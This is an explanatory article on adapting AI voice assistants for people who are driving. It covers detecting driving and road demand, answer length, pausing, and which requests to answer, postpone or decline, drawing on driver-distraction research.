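A phone with no connection to the car has to use its own sensors. Satellite positioning gives the phone's speed, and a map can show whether the phone is following a road or a railway. But at a red light, a phone in a car looks much like a phone on the pavement, so the app has to consider that the phone was moving at 50 km/h a few seconds earlier.

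Cameras aimed at the driver reveal more about attention than about who is talking. Because the same gaze can mean different things, *EyeCue* (2026) combines gaze with video of the road. In its example, a driver who looks at a traffic light while waiting for it to change is attentive, but one who stares at a parked vehicle while driving straight ahead seems distracted. NHTSA plans a simulator study of driver-monitoring systems with 48 participants, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Studies In-Car Driver Monitoring Systems* (2026). Europe bans passing data from the required distraction cameras to third parties, so most assistants can't use them there.

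Road noise is weaker evidence that the user is driving. A clicking indicator or a horn suggests that the user is in a vehicle, but a taxi passenger's microphone picks up the same sounds, and noise-reduction software may remove them.

Most drivers have no reason to mention that they are driving. If a user does say "I'm driving", the assistant should believe it, because that is better evidence than a speed reading from the phone. The assistant should be a little more cautious about "I'm the passenger", because a driver may say it to get round a restriction.

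### Passengers, buses and parked cars

Companies have shown NHTSA three ways to tell a driver's phone from a passenger's:

- transmitters in the car give the driver's seat a different signal from the other seats
- sensors in the seats detect who is holding the phone, using the body's conductivity
- the phone restricts itself above a certain speed, and unlocks for anyone who completes a quick task that is nearly impossible while driving

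The unlocking task is a poor fit for an assistant because a determined driver may attempt it. A camera can avoid that problem. In *Automatically identifying a mobile phone user's position within a vehicle*, Knutson, Kramer and colleagues (2021) used the phone's camera to identify whether its user was in the driver's seat, and were right 94.9 percent of the time. However, the user has to allow camera access, and the method doesn't work when the phone is in a pocket.

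Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to know whether the driver or a passenger is speaking. If a passenger asks about a blood test through the driver's CarPlay session, the driver also hears the answer over the car's speakers. Listening usually takes little attention, but the result might be the driver's own, and hearing it could distract them. A sensible rule would be to keep answers short in any car session, while letting passengers do tasks that a driver shouldn't.

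A bus or train passenger's phone moves at road speed but normally isn't connected to a car. The passenger may also mention a stop or a platform. If it's still unclear whether the user is driving, the assistant can ask once, before a demanding task. Asking before every answer would add another distraction.

A driver stopped at a red light is still driving. They have more attention to spare for the moment, but the light may change before a 30-second answer ends. CarPlay can stay connected in a parked car while the driver waits for a child or charges the battery, so a connection doesn't prove that the user is driving. If the app can't read which gear the car is in, a long period without movement suggests that the car is parked, though it could also be in a traffic jam.

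The hardest case to detect is a driver listening to someone else's conversation with the assistant. For example, a user at a kitchen table might ask about a blood test while their partner, who is driving, listens on speakerphone. The user's phone is stationary, so only the conversation or background noise can reveal that a driver is listening. The assistant should therefore act on a remark such as "he's on the motorway".

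### How sure the assistant has to be

Since no signal is certain, the assistant needs a rule for acting on a probability. Suppose that treating a driver as a passenger costs nine times as much as treating a passenger as a driver. These costs are illustrative, not measured. If p is the probability that the user is driving:

- applying the driving policy has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), because it is a mistake only when the user isn't driving
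- leaving it off has an expected cost of 9 × p

If p is the chance that the user is driving, applying the policy has a lower expected loss than leaving it off when 9p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 10 percent. Suppose a phone is moving along a road at 60 km/h with no car connection, and the chance that its user is driving is 25 percent. The expected loss is 0.75 with the policy and 2.25 without it, so the assistant should apply it even though the user probably isn't driving.

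A single threshold for the whole policy is too crude, because some changes do more harm than others when the assistant gets it wrong. The general formula is:

threshold = cost of restricting a non-driver / (cost of restricting a non-driver + cost of not restricting a driver)

With costs that are again illustrative:

| Change | Cost of restricting a non-driver | Cost of not restricting a driver | Threshold |
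|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Refusing a demanding task | 20 | 30 | 40% |

When there is a 25 percent chance that the user is driving, the assistant should shorten its answers but not refuse the task. A passenger who gets a short answer can ask for more and lose only a few seconds, but a refusal leaves them without help. A refusal may also lead a driver to do the task by hand.

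The probability that a detector is right about a particular user depends on the share of users who are driving as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector as accurate as Knutson and colleagues' mislabels drivers and passengers at the same rate, and 800 of every 1,000 people who use an assistant in a car are drivers. It would label about 41 of the drivers and about 190 of the 200 passengers as passengers. Of those 231 people, 18 percent would be driving. That is above the threshold for shorter answers, so a "passenger" result from a fairly accurate camera wouldn't justify long ones.

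### How demanding the driving is

An assistant needs to know how demanding the driving is as well as whether its user is driving, because demand varies widely. For more than twenty years, carmakers have tried to measure it with workload managers, systems that hold back non-essential information when a driver seems overloaded. WardsAuto reported in 2004 that some Saab and Volvo models already had rudimentary versions.

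Volvo's system, IDIS, introduced in the S40, estimated the driver's workload from steering movements, changes of speed and use of the indicators. When the workload rose above a certain level, IDIS delayed phone calls and text messages and let only urgent safety messages through. It told the driver about a missed call once the workload had fallen, and the driver could switch the system off. Such systems can plausibly improve safety. *Driver Workload Management During Cell Phone Conversations* (Wood and Hurwitz, 2005) found that drivers in a simulator braked earlier when the experimenters suspended an intense phone call as the car ahead slowed.

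Bad moments are harder to recognise on real roads. In *Is Now A Good Time?* (Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues, 2019), 63 people drove for about 50 minutes on freeway, suburban and city roads. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recording asked whether it was a good time to receive non-urgent information. The drivers said yes 78 percent of the time, often because they were waiting at a light or driving straight. They tended to say no when they were merging, turning, braking or working out directions. They said no 33 percent of the time when they had left the planned route, up from 19 percent, and a navigation app can easily detect when a driver has left the route.

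Data on speed, steering, braking and acceleration predicted the answers poorly. When the researchers' model caught 80 percent of the bad moments, it also wrongly rejected 65 percent of the good ones. Adding perfect knowledge of the next three seconds helped only somewhat. Some reasons for the answers don't show up in a car's own data, such as a cyclist nearby or, for one driver, changing lanes in front of a Ferrari.

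*Interrupting Drivers for Interactions* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2018) measured how well 29 drivers coped on real roads when a system prompted them to do spoken n-back memory tasks. For each task, the researchers checked whether the driving got worse, how many mistakes the driver made in the task, and how hard it felt. Driving got worse in 147 of the 1,388 tasks, and 449 tasks failed at least one of the three checks.

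Kim and colleagues' model for driving safety did much better than the one by Semmens and colleagues, though the comparison is loose because Kim's model predicts whether drivers can cope and Semmens's predicts whether they want to listen. The safety model caught 129 of the 147 unsafe moments and wrongly flagged only 45 of the 1,241 safe ones. When the researchers counted a failure on any of the three tests as a bad moment, a combined model missed 140 of the 449 bad moments. They also gave their models information about nearby cars and the difficulty of the coming task. The difficulty helped in every round of training, which is encouraging because an assistant can estimate how demanding an answer will be before speaking it.

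The drivers almost always agreed to start a task, but about a third of the tasks then failed a test. One driver said afterwards, "I didn't know I had made that many errors." A driver's consent is therefore weak evidence of spare attention, though a "no" is still worth obeying. For the same reason, the answers that Semmens and colleagues collected are limited as evidence about safety.

A simple design, which neither team tested as a whole, would have three levels of demand:

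- low: driving straight at a steady speed, or waiting at a light
- high: merging, turning across traffic, braking hard or trying to get back on route
- medium: everything else

Rain could raise the demand by one level, and the assistant could detect it from the wipers, although neither team's model used rain. The assistant also has to update the grade during an answer, because the road can change completely in the 30 seconds that an answer takes. Kim and colleagues' best model used data from the two seconds before each task.

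### When the car does some of the driving

Automation makes gear and speed harder to interpret. At Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering standards body SAE International, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system is on but must take over when alerted. Both cars would count as moving under Android's definitions, so the assistant also needs to know which system is on.

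An assistant should apply its full driving policy when the driver is using Level 2 automation. Workload managers are less reliable then, because smooth steering may be the car's doing and no longer shows that the driver is coping. They would have to estimate demand more from the road ahead and from where the driver is looking.

At Level 3, longer answers are reasonable while the system is on, but the assistant should stop talking as soon as the car asks the driver to take over. The Utah group found that the mental load from a voice task can take up to 27 seconds to wear off, and the driver may have less time than that to take over. An absorbing conversation about a diagnosis could therefore be a problem even when the driver is allowed to look away from the road.

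*Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could help drivers of Level 3 automated cars stay ready to take over. The model used road conditions and eye tracking to decide when to advise drivers to pay attention. In a simulator study with data from 36 people, this advice was compared with fixed spoken warnings. Averaged over four stretches of road, the number of secondary tasks, such as reading tweets or drinking water, fell from 4.7 per five-minute stretch with the fixed warnings to 3.8 with the model's advice. But on the riskiest stretch, in heavy evening traffic, it rose from 1.7 to 3.1. Designers should therefore check each level of demand separately, because an average can hide a poor result where attention matters most.

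People also differ in when they want to hear from a self-driving car. *Non-Emergency Notification Timing in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Gupta and Martelaro, 2025) identified four groups of people in a desktop simulator study. One group was always available, and another put their own activity first. For the third, availability depended on the content of the task, and for the fourth, on their state of mind. An assistant could learn these preferences for use during long stretches of automated driving, but it shouldn't delay a handover to accommodate them.

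### Keeping the signals private

The two strongest signals, a car session and the current gear, are also among the least intrusive because they reveal little about the user. A location history can reveal much more, such as which clinic the user visited for a blood test. In its phone proposal, NHTSA encouraged companies to limit the privacy risks of connecting phones to cars but recommended no particular method.

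The car or phone could reasonably process the raw data itself and send the model only a short description, such as "probably driving, high demand, automation off". The model doesn't need coordinates, video or a record of the car's speed to shorten an answer. A camera would be hard to justify if a car session and the selected gear already make it certain enough that the user is driving.

Even the short description becomes sensitive if the company stores it with the conversation. After a crash, an insurer or a court might want to know that the driver had been discussing a diabetes diagnosis in heavy traffic. The app should delete the description soon after the drive by default, and tell users if it keeps anything longer.

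## How long answers should be and when to pause

When a user is driving, the simplest change an assistant can make is to say less. The Gemini Live road test only partly supports this. Monk and colleagues found about the same load in short and long conversations, so a short answer doesn't seem to make each second of listening easier, but it ends sooner and leaves the driver less to remember.

### What a short answer saves

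Suppose the detection response task buzzes every four seconds, and the driver misses 43 percent of the buzzes, as in the longer Gemini conversations. The driver would miss about 8 buzzes during a 72-second answer and 1 or 2 during a 14-second one.

The saving is smaller if the mental load continues after the answer ends. With older voice systems, the Utah group found that it lasted up to 27 seconds more. If today's assistants have the same effect, a 14-second answer occupies the driver for up to 41 seconds and a 72-second answer for up to 99. Three 14-second answers, spaced half a minute apart, would occupy the driver for up to 123 seconds in total, more than the single long answer, and that excludes the time the driver spends asking.

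For a driver, asking a question is probably harder than listening to the answer. In two experiments by Lee, Cerisano and colleagues (2017), people did a continuous tracking task during natural conversation and tracked worse while talking than while listening. Monk and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier driving research, though listening also measurably impaired performance.

An answer can be too short. If a driver asks about a blood test result, "It's a bit high" takes about two seconds to say, but the driver then has to ask how high it is, whether it means diabetes and what to do next.

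Short exchanges can also break up a driver's view of the road. Between glances at the screen, drivers in the Gemini Live test watched the road for an average of 3.9 seconds in single exchanges and 7.4 seconds in longer conversations. The taps that start and stop Gemini Live probably explain much of the difference between those averages. Monk and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers can regain awareness of the traffic in six seconds. An assistant that closes after each brief answer and needs two taps to reopen could therefore lose some of the benefit of being brief.

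None of these studies compared short and long answers to the same question. A reasonable starting point would be 30 to 50 words, or 12 to 20 seconds of speech. Developers could then lengthen the kinds of answers that drivers often follow up with questions. The limit shouldn't apply when the driver asks for something long, such as the story and the game of 20 questions that drivers requested in the simulator study by Bond and colleagues.

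### A 180-word answer in 35 words

Assume that the assistant answers the blood-test question while the car is moving. This invented answer has the habits of a typical chatbot:

> Great question! HbA1c, also called glycated haemoglobin, measures how much sugar has attached to your red blood cells, so it reflects your average blood sugar over the past two to three months. There are three main ranges. Below 5.7 percent is normal, 5.7 to 6.4 percent is prediabetes, and 6.5 percent or higher is in the diabetes range. At 6.8, your result is in the diabetes range. However, doctors usually confirm this with a second test, because anaemia, pregnancy and some inherited blood conditions can make the reading misleading. If the second test agrees, treatment often starts with changes to diet, more exercise and losing weight, and many people also take a medicine called metformin. Your doctor may also check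 your eyes, feet, kidneys, blood pressure and cholesterol. If you have blurred vision, are very thirsty or feel ill, you should get medical help promptly. I've put a simple chart of the ranges on your screen so you can compare them. Would you like me to suggest a diabetes-friendly meal plan next, or explain in more detail how metformin works?

At 150 words a minute, this takes 72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 2 km. The driver asked what 6.8 means and has to wait about 27 seconds, or 750 metres, to find out. The next version has 35 words and takes 14 seconds, or about 400 metres:

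> That's in the diabetes range, but one test usually isn't enough for a diagnosis, so your doctor should repeat it. If your vision is blurred or you feel ill, stop somewhere safe and get help.

| Part of the long answer | In the short answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | Cut | It tells the driver nothing |
| How the test works | Cut | The driver asked what the result means |
| The three ranges | Only the one that applies | Comparing them means remembering several numbers |
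| The result is in the diabetes range | Moved to the start | It answers the question |
| The need for a second test | Kept | Without it, the result sounds like a diagnosis |
| Why a reading can mislead | Cut | The doctor can check this |
| Treatment and further checks | Cut | They matter only after a diagnosis |
| Blurred vision or feeling ill | Kept, with advice to stop | It affects the driving and can't wait |
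| The chart and the closing question | Cut | One invites a glance, the other more talk |

When the assistant shortens an answer, it should keep a warning if the driver may have to act on it before the drive ends, or if the main point would mislead without it. For example, when answering a question about a hay-fever tablet, it should keep the warning that the tablet can cause drowsiness, even if it cuts everything else.

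The short version leaves out great thirst, a common sign of high blood sugar, so a driver who is thirsty but otherwise feels well won't learn that it matters. Developers who use shortened medical answers as examples should have a doctor check what was cut.

### Rules for the form of an answer

The conclusion should come first, because the driver may have to stop listening at any moment. Someone who reaches a roundabout 20 seconds into the long answer has heard two ranges but not the conclusion. The evidence for this rule is indirect. Horrey and Wickens rated spoken digits as more demanding than displayed ones, and a driver also has a lot to remember if three ranges come before the one that applies is identified.

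Long lists have the same problem, as Jenness and colleagues found when drivers chose a restaurant by listening to the options. *LoCar* (2026), a benchmark for in-car assistants, accepts a troubleshooting checklist as valid only if it has fewer than three items. That is a design choice, not a finding about drivers, but two options at a time is a sensible limit. The assistant could say, "There's a charger in five minutes, or a cheaper one in twenty."

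The answer should also make sense without the screen. This rule has a drawback, since the display helped the drivers who were choosing restaurants, and Kirmayr and colleagues cite research in which text summaries beside speech helped people remember what they had heard. A few words on the screen, where the platform allows them, may be useful to a driver who has stopped. But an assistant that says "have a look at the chart" to a moving driver is asking them to take their eyes off the road without knowing what is in front of the car.

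Drivers need to be able to silence the assistant with a word or a button on the steering wheel. One person Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed said, "I should be able to tell it not to talk." Interrupting doesn't always work well. When some people in the Gemini Live test talked over the assistant, it started a new response before finishing the previous one.

Finally, an answer shouldn't end with a question whose only purpose is to keep the conversation going, because it invites the driver to speak, and speaking is harder than listening. The assistant should still ask questions it needs answered to do the task. If the driver asks it to call Anna and there are two Annas in the contacts, it has to ask which one, and *LoCar* gives credit for clarifying an ambiguous request instead of guessing. Another exception is a sleepy driver on an empty road, since questions seem to help such drivers stay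 alert.

### Progress updates during long tasks

An assistant that searches emails, finds a charger and plans a route may need half a minute to produce a result. Kirmayr and colleagues tested whether it should describe its progress or work in silence. They recruited 45 people from a car company, and each did eight tasks, half while "driving" and half while parked. Shorter tasks had three steps and took 26 seconds, and longer ones had six steps and took 45.

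In the silent version, people heard a click and saw the words "I am planning…". They then heard nothing until the final answer began, after 18 seconds in the shorter tasks and 33 in the longer ones. In the other version, the assistant gave an update every five seconds, such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts", and then a shorter final answer. Both versions finished at the same time.

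| Rating | Average change with updates | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | about 1.2 points higher | 1.01 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | about 0.3 points higher | 0.38 |
| Task load (0 to 100) | about 4 points lower | −0.26 |

Updates made the assistant seem much faster, although it wasn't. They also improved ratings of the overall experience, with an effect size of 0.54. Effect size compares the average change with how much people's ratings varied, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Task load fell slightly, although the researchers had expected the extra speech to raise it. Most of that fall came from lower frustration, while ratings of mental demand and time pressure didn't change significantly.

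These results are weak evidence about driving. People sat in a car mock-up with a dummy steering wheel and clicked a mouse to stop a simulated car from drifting out of its lane, with no traffic to watch. They rated task load only slightly higher during this task than when parked, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the task may have been too easy to resemble driving. All four outcomes were people's own ratings, which can miss load that a detection response task detects.

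Updates also spread the speech over a longer period. In the longer task, users who got updates listened on and off from the fifth second to the 45th. In the silent version, the assistant spoke only for the last 12 seconds, so a driver could have watched the road for the first 33. Kirmayr and colleagues cite ten seconds as the longest that a system can keep a waiting user's attention, but when the user is driving, it is good for their attention to return to the traffic.

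Silence has risks too, because people may think the system has failed and look at the screen to check. A compromise, which the study didn't test, would be to give one early update that shows the assistant has understood ("Looking for Mr Bergheim's address"), then stay silent until it has a result or needs a decision. The interviews give some support for adjusting the amount of detail. People wanted more while they were learning to trust the assistant and less once it had proved reliable, except when a request was ambiguous or a mistake would be serious, as with emails. They disagreed about updates during music.

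### Why a passenger may be easier to talk to than a caller

A passenger, unlike a caller, can see when the driving gets hard. In 2005, Crundall, Bains and colleagues had drivers play a word game on real roads with either a passenger or someone on the phone. Drivers and passengers talked less on the most demanding urban roads, but phone conversations didn't slow down in the same way.

In a simulator study by Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer, drivers on the phone were more likely to drift out of their lane and miss their exit than drivers with a passenger (*Drivers Distracted More by Cell Phones Than by Passengers*, University of Utah, 2008). Passengers talked more about the traffic, adjusted the conversation when driving got harder and pointed out things such as exit signs.

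In *Providing Views of the Driving Scene to Drivers' Conversation Partners*, University of Illinois researchers had students drive a simulated highway where other cars merged unexpectedly. The students drove alone, with a passenger, on a hands-free call, and on a call with a partner who could see live video of the road and the driver's face. According to Pacific Standard's *Distracted While Driving?*, drivers had about 6.5 collisions per hundred sudden merges on calls without video and 3.4 on calls with it. With video, the two people spoke in shorter stretches and mentioned the traffic more often.

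Even talking on the video call was probably less safe than driving alone in silence. The paper's summary says the collision rate was the same for both, but Pacific Standard reports that it was roughly twice as high on the video call. The University of Illinois' *Talking while driving safest with someone who can see what you see* also says driving alone is safest. Collisions were rare enough that a twofold difference might not have been statistically significant.

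The partner doesn't seem to need a complete view. *Characterizing the Effect of Videophone Conversations on Intersection Driving Performance*, a follow-up by Gaspar, Carbonari and colleagues with 60 younger and 60 older adults, used junctions where the remote partner couldn't see cars coming from the sides. Drivers still started their turns sooner than on an ordinary call, and both people talked more about the traffic. The researchers suggest the partner may only need to know that a junction is coming up, which an assistant could tell from a map.

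### The evidence against passengers

Caird, Simmons and colleagues (2018), in *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?*, combined 93 studies with 4,382 participants and found that talking with a passenger impaired driving about as much as talking on a phone. Schneider and Kiesler (2005), in *Calling While Driving*, found that both passengers and remote callers distracted drivers in two simulators. In *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger*, Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008) found that people drove worst with a normal passenger, while a passenger who couldn't see the road made no difference. They suspect that the easy topic (holidays) and their participants' casual attitude affected the result.

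One likely reason for the conflict is that passengers help only by changing the conversation, and many experiments give them little chance to do so. Caird and colleagues included studies that used set mental tasks instead of natural talk, and a passenger reading out test questions can't easily skip a few. Other passengers are free to adjust but ignore the road, and Gaspar and colleagues point to evidence that they can be as distracting as a caller.

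Charlton (2009), in *Driving while conversing*, tested this idea more directly. Some conversation partners could see the driver's situation, including hazards, through a window into the simulator. They gave few warnings and seldom slowed the conversation, and driving suffered much as it did with an ordinary phone call. In-car passengers slowed the conversation as the driver approached a hazard, and their drivers did better.

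Charlton then modified a phone to emit warning tones. The conversations became similar to those with passengers, and people drove nearly as well as when they weren't talking. The tones may have helped partly by alerting the drivers themselves. Even so, this is probably the most useful result for designing an assistant, because it suggests that a partner who can't see the road can still behave like a good passenger if they get cues and habitually respond to them. A developer can make an assistant respond to every cue.

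### Pausing and resuming

An assistant can keep talking when the driving is easy. *Fast cars, slow words?* (Hansen, Fuhrmeister and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people spoke during easy and difficult driving tasks, and found that speaking and driving interfered with each other only when the driving was difficult. People's speech and driving also got worse together. A driver who starts to hesitate while speaking may therefore be dealing with something on the road, so the assistant should wait instead of filling the pause with "Did you mean…?"

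When traffic-demand signals show that the driving has become difficult, the assistant could follow these steps, which are a proposal:

1. Stop at the end of the phrase, or immediately if the car brakes hard.
2. Play one short, quiet tone, so that the driver knows it has paused and not failed, then stay silent.
3. Continue when the driver says "go on" or asks something. If the unspoken part contains an urgent warning, give it as soon as the road is calm.
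4. Begin with a few words of context, and repeat the interrupted sentence from the start.

The last step matters because the driver may have stopped listening before the assistant stopped talking. If the assistant broke off after "one test usually isn't enough", it should resume with "About your blood test: one test usually isn't enough for a diagnosis", not with "for a diagnosis".

The signals for when to pause are unreliable, and pausing too often would annoy the driver. An assistant that paused whenever the model by Semmens and colleagues flagged a bad moment would interrupt most long answers unnecessarily, and the driver would need some effort to follow the answer again after each pause.

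Short answers reduce this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that difficult moments arrive at random, once every two minutes on average. The chance that at least one begins during an answer of *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−t/120), which is about 45 percent for the 72-second answer and 11 percent for the 14-second one. An assistant with no access to traffic signals can't pause at the right time, but if its answers are short, it will usually finish before the next difficult moment begins.

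## Which requests to answer, postpone or decline

A driver may ask for help that the assistant can't usefully give in 14 seconds, such as going through a contract, practising for a job interview or joining a video call. The assistant then has to decide whether to help now, later or not at all.

*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven possible responses to a command for the car itself. The assistant can carry out the command, refuse it, ask what the speaker means, ask for confirmation, leave the driver to do it by hand, treat the situation as an emergency, or do nothing because it has no such function. The right response depends on the situation. For example, unlocking the doors may be fine in a parked car but not at highway speed. Most requests to a chatbot aren't commands to a car, though, so an assistant needs a broader procedure.

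### Five questions, in order

The procedure below is a proposal. The assistant works through the questions from top to bottom.

| Question | Response if the answer is yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bear on safety now? | Answer at once | "There's smoke coming from the bonnet" |
| Does it need eyes or hands? | Offer a version that needs neither, or wait until parked | "Show me photos of the flat" |
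| Must the driver hold many items in mind? | Do the work and return one decision | "Which of these five hotels is best?" |
| Is the result hard to undo? | Prepare it and ask for a yes, or wait until parked if it needs careful thought | "Accept the job offer" |
| Is it likely to upset? | Give a short version and save the rest | "What does an HbA1c of 6.8 mean?" |

If every answer is no, the assistant replies as briefly as it would to any other question from a driver. A yes to the safety question ends the procedure. If several of the other answers are yes, the assistant chooses the response that demands the least from the driver.

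The assistant should first check whether a request concerns safety, because a delay could do harm. Next, it should check whether answering would require the driver to look away from the road or handle a phone, because the crash evidence against both is much stronger than the evidence against talking. Last, it should consider whether the answer might upset the driver, because the evidence on upset is thinner and drivers have a strong claim to decide what they want to hear. On a demanding stretch of road, the assistant should deal only with safety and postpone everything else until the driving gets easier.

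The assistant should decline, with a reason, only when waiting wouldn't help. Some requests are dangerous in themselves, such as asking how to fool the system that checks for hands on the wheel. In *DriveSafe*, Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026) tested six older language models, which often failed to refuse unsafe driving requests. Other requests make sense only as a way to pass the time on the road, so postponing them would be pointless.

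An assistant that follows "Do the work and return one decision" should make sure the driver has the relevant facts before deciding. In *ProVoice* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, a driver is about to arrive at a café with no parking. One version of the assistant asks whether it should look for a parking spot, and after a "yes" it announces that it has redirected the car to a car park that costs £2 an hour. It would be better to search first and then ask, "The café has no parking. There's a car park 0.2 miles away for £2 an hour. Shall I take you there?" The driver still says one word, but knows the price before agreeing.

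### Six requests

| Request | What decides it | Response | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A red light shaped like an oil can has come on" | Safety | Answer at once | "That's low oil pressure. Stop as soon as it's safe and switch off the engine." |
| "Go through this contract with me" | Many items, hard to undo | Wait until parked | "You don't have to sign until Friday. I'll mark anything unusual for you to read when you're parked." |
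| "Help me rehearse for my job interview" | May upset | Short version, save the rest | "Let's take one question at a time. I'll save my comments for later." |
| "Tell Sam I'm running late" | Hard to undo | Do the work, return one decision | "To Sam Lee: 'I'll be there at 6:20.' Send it?" |
| "Give me sums to do in my head" | Many items | Decline with a reason | "Sums take too much attention while you're driving. I can put on a podcast." |
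| "Video call Mia" | Eyes | Offer a version without pictures | "I'll call Mia with sound only." |

**The warning light.** If the driver mentions only "a light" and the assistant can't read the car's fault data, it should ask one question, such as whether the light is red or amber. Usually red means stop and amber means get the car checked soon. If the assistant still can't identify the light, it should give the cautious advice instead of asking more questions, because a driver who studies the dashboard to describe a symbol isn't watching the road.

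Reading a contract's clauses aloud would keep the driver's eyes free, but the driver would probably remember them badly. In *Cars, Calls, and Cognition*, Iqbal, Ju and Horvitz (2010) had 18 people each take 81 short hands-free calls in a driving simulator. In each call, they listened to a news item, answered questions about themselves or gave directions. Afterwards they made an average of 0.19 mistakes per call about what they had heard or discussed, compared with 0.12 for calls they took when they weren't driving. They generally remembered the news items worst.

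Rosenblatt (2010), in *Hazards to family relationships from cell phone usage while driving*, argues that drivers who miss details on a call may guess wrong and lose money on a poor decision. Although this is an argument rather than an experimental result, a wrong guess about a contract could clearly lose the driver money. If the deadline for a contract will pass before the driver arrives, the assistant can offer to ask for more time or to find a place where the driver can stop and read it.

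**The interview rehearsal.** Google recommends using a drive to rehearse for an important meeting. Iqbal and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because questions that made drivers search their memories did the most harm. When drivers were trying to handle the road and the call equally well and something unexpected happened on the road, they had about one collision per minute of answering questions, and none while listening or giving directions. Collisions were rare overall (53 in 1,458 calls), so the exact rate is unreliable.

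Practising an interview question such as "Tell me about a time you failed" may make an anxious candidate more anxious while driving, but the drive may also be the last chance to practise. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to ask one question at a time on easy roads, set no time limit and save feedback until after the drive. The driver should be able to abandon an answer halfway.

A driver can't reliably take back a message that someone has read. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people how much 14 car functions should do by themselves. The scale was 0 (the user acts without help), 1 (the system makes suggestions), 2 (the system needs approval), 3 (the system acts unless the user objects) and 4 (the system acts alone). Most functions averaged between 1 and 2. Weather updates scored highest, at 2.77, and starting a movie scored 0.53.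 Communication and entertainment ranked lowest. People answered at home, and the survey didn't describe any driving situation, so the scores show general preferences.

The assistant should send a message only after the driver says yes, and keep the draft if the driver doesn't answer. Sending unless the driver objects would also be a poor choice for safety, because a silent driver may be agreeing or may be watching a cyclist. If the message gives an arrival time, the assistant should take it from the navigation system where it can, so that the driver doesn't have to check a guess. If the driver dictates a furious message to an employer, the assistant can offer once to keep it as a draft until after the drive.

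**The arithmetic game.** A podcast is a safer offer, because mental sums are part of OSPAN, the task at the top of the Utah scale. Games that make people picture things may be no better. The University of Sussex describes an experiment in which people who mentally moved around an imaginary grid were more likely to miss hazards at the edge of their vision. If a sleepy driver needs questions to stay alert, the questions don't have to involve arithmetic.

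The assistant can turn off the picture in a video call and keep the sound. If the driver is due in a work meeting, the assistant can join with sound only and save a summary of anything the others show on screen. Letting the caller see the road could help, as it did in the Illinois simulator. But the video should go only from the car to the caller, and the feature would have to be built into the car so that the driver doesn't adjust a phone camera while driving.

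### Emotional conversations at the wheel

In 2011, Briggs, Hole and Land tested whether a conversation distracts drivers more when they find its topic emotional. According to Live Science's *Talking About Spiders Could Cause Car Crashes*, they recruited 26 people, half of them terrified of spiders. Everyone drove a simulator at 50 mph, once in silence and once while answering questions about spiders on a hands-free phone, such as whether they could remove a spider from a room. Both groups had the same conversation, so the main difference between them was how emotional they found it.

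Both groups drove worse while talking. The people with the phobia made more errors, such as failing to signal or having a collision, and found it much harder to stay at 50 mph. Changes in their heart rates suggested a higher mental workload, and their gaze narrowed to a small area straight ahead.

Lansdown and Stephens (2012), in *Couples, contentious conversations, mobile telephone use and driving*, used arguments instead of fear. They had 20 couples, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Car Talk* describes how the experiment worked:

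1. Each partner wrote down and ranked five things the couple kept disagreeing about.
2. The more experienced driver, nearly always the man, followed an SUV in a simulator while its speed rose and fell by up to 10 mph.
3. The couple argued in the car, argued over a hands-free phone, and chatted in the car about something neutral.
4. At the end, the couple talked about what they loved in their relationship, so that the experiment did no lasting harm.

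The arguments made drivers angrier, increased their workload, and worsened their steering and their control of speed and distance. They drove worst when the partner was in the car. Lansdown and Stephens suggest that drivers may find it easier to put the driving first when the other person isn't there. An assistant should be even easier to ignore, because drivers don't need to apologise to it afterwards. But the experiment had no silent drive, so we can't tell from it how much worse arguing is than not talking.

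A third simulator study, *Differing Types of Cellular Phone Conversations and Dangerous Driving* (Dula, Martin and colleagues, 2011), compared drivers who had no call, a mundane call, or a call from someone who argued against one of their deeply held beliefs. Drivers who had the argument drove more dangerously than both other groups on every measure except traffic-light violations. The mundane call made a significant difference only to time spent speeding and crossings of the centre line.

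In all three studies, talking interfered more with driving when the conversation was emotional. But the studies used simulators, and the drivers talked about phobias or quarrelled. None of the drivers received bad news or talked to an assistant, which has no reason to try to win an argument.

Dingus and colleagues studied drivers on real roads and found that those who were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated had nearly ten times the crash risk of alert, sober drivers doing nothing else, as Virginia Tech reports. The figure covers people whose distress was obvious on video, whatever its cause, and some of them may also have been driving aggressively. Bond and colleagues cite earlier work that found no consistent link between particular emotions and driving performance. The assistant shouldn't treat every sad driver as a danger, but a driver who is crying needs a simple conversation and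 perhaps a place to stop. Ending the conversation won't calm them down, so postponing a topic can help before a driver is upset but helps much less afterwards.

### Difficult, upsetting and urgent topics

A topic may be called "hard" only because it is difficult to understand, as quantum theory is for most people, or only because it is upsetting, like the news that a dog has died. An assistant that treats these two kinds of topic alike will restrict the wrong conversations.

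A question's difficulty alone is a weak reason to postpone it. In *It is not good to talk*, Kunar, Cole and colleagues (2018) had 30 people track four of eight moving discs on a screen while answering questions. Some questions were easy, such as "when is your birthday?" Others took thought, such as whether they would rather keep the body or the mind of a 30-year-old until they were 90. Both kinds made people slower and less accurate than they were in silence, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. In separate experiments, overhearing other people's conversations had little effect.

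Participants in this study weren't driving, and they rated the difficult questions only 3.9 out of 7 for difficulty, compared with 2.9 for the easy ones. Kunar and colleagues also describe a simulator study in which people drove worse when they had to judge whether sentences made sense while remembering the first words of the previous four sentences. Most of that load came from having to remember the words. The proposed procedure therefore includes a question about how much the driver must hold in mind, but none about how difficult the subject is.

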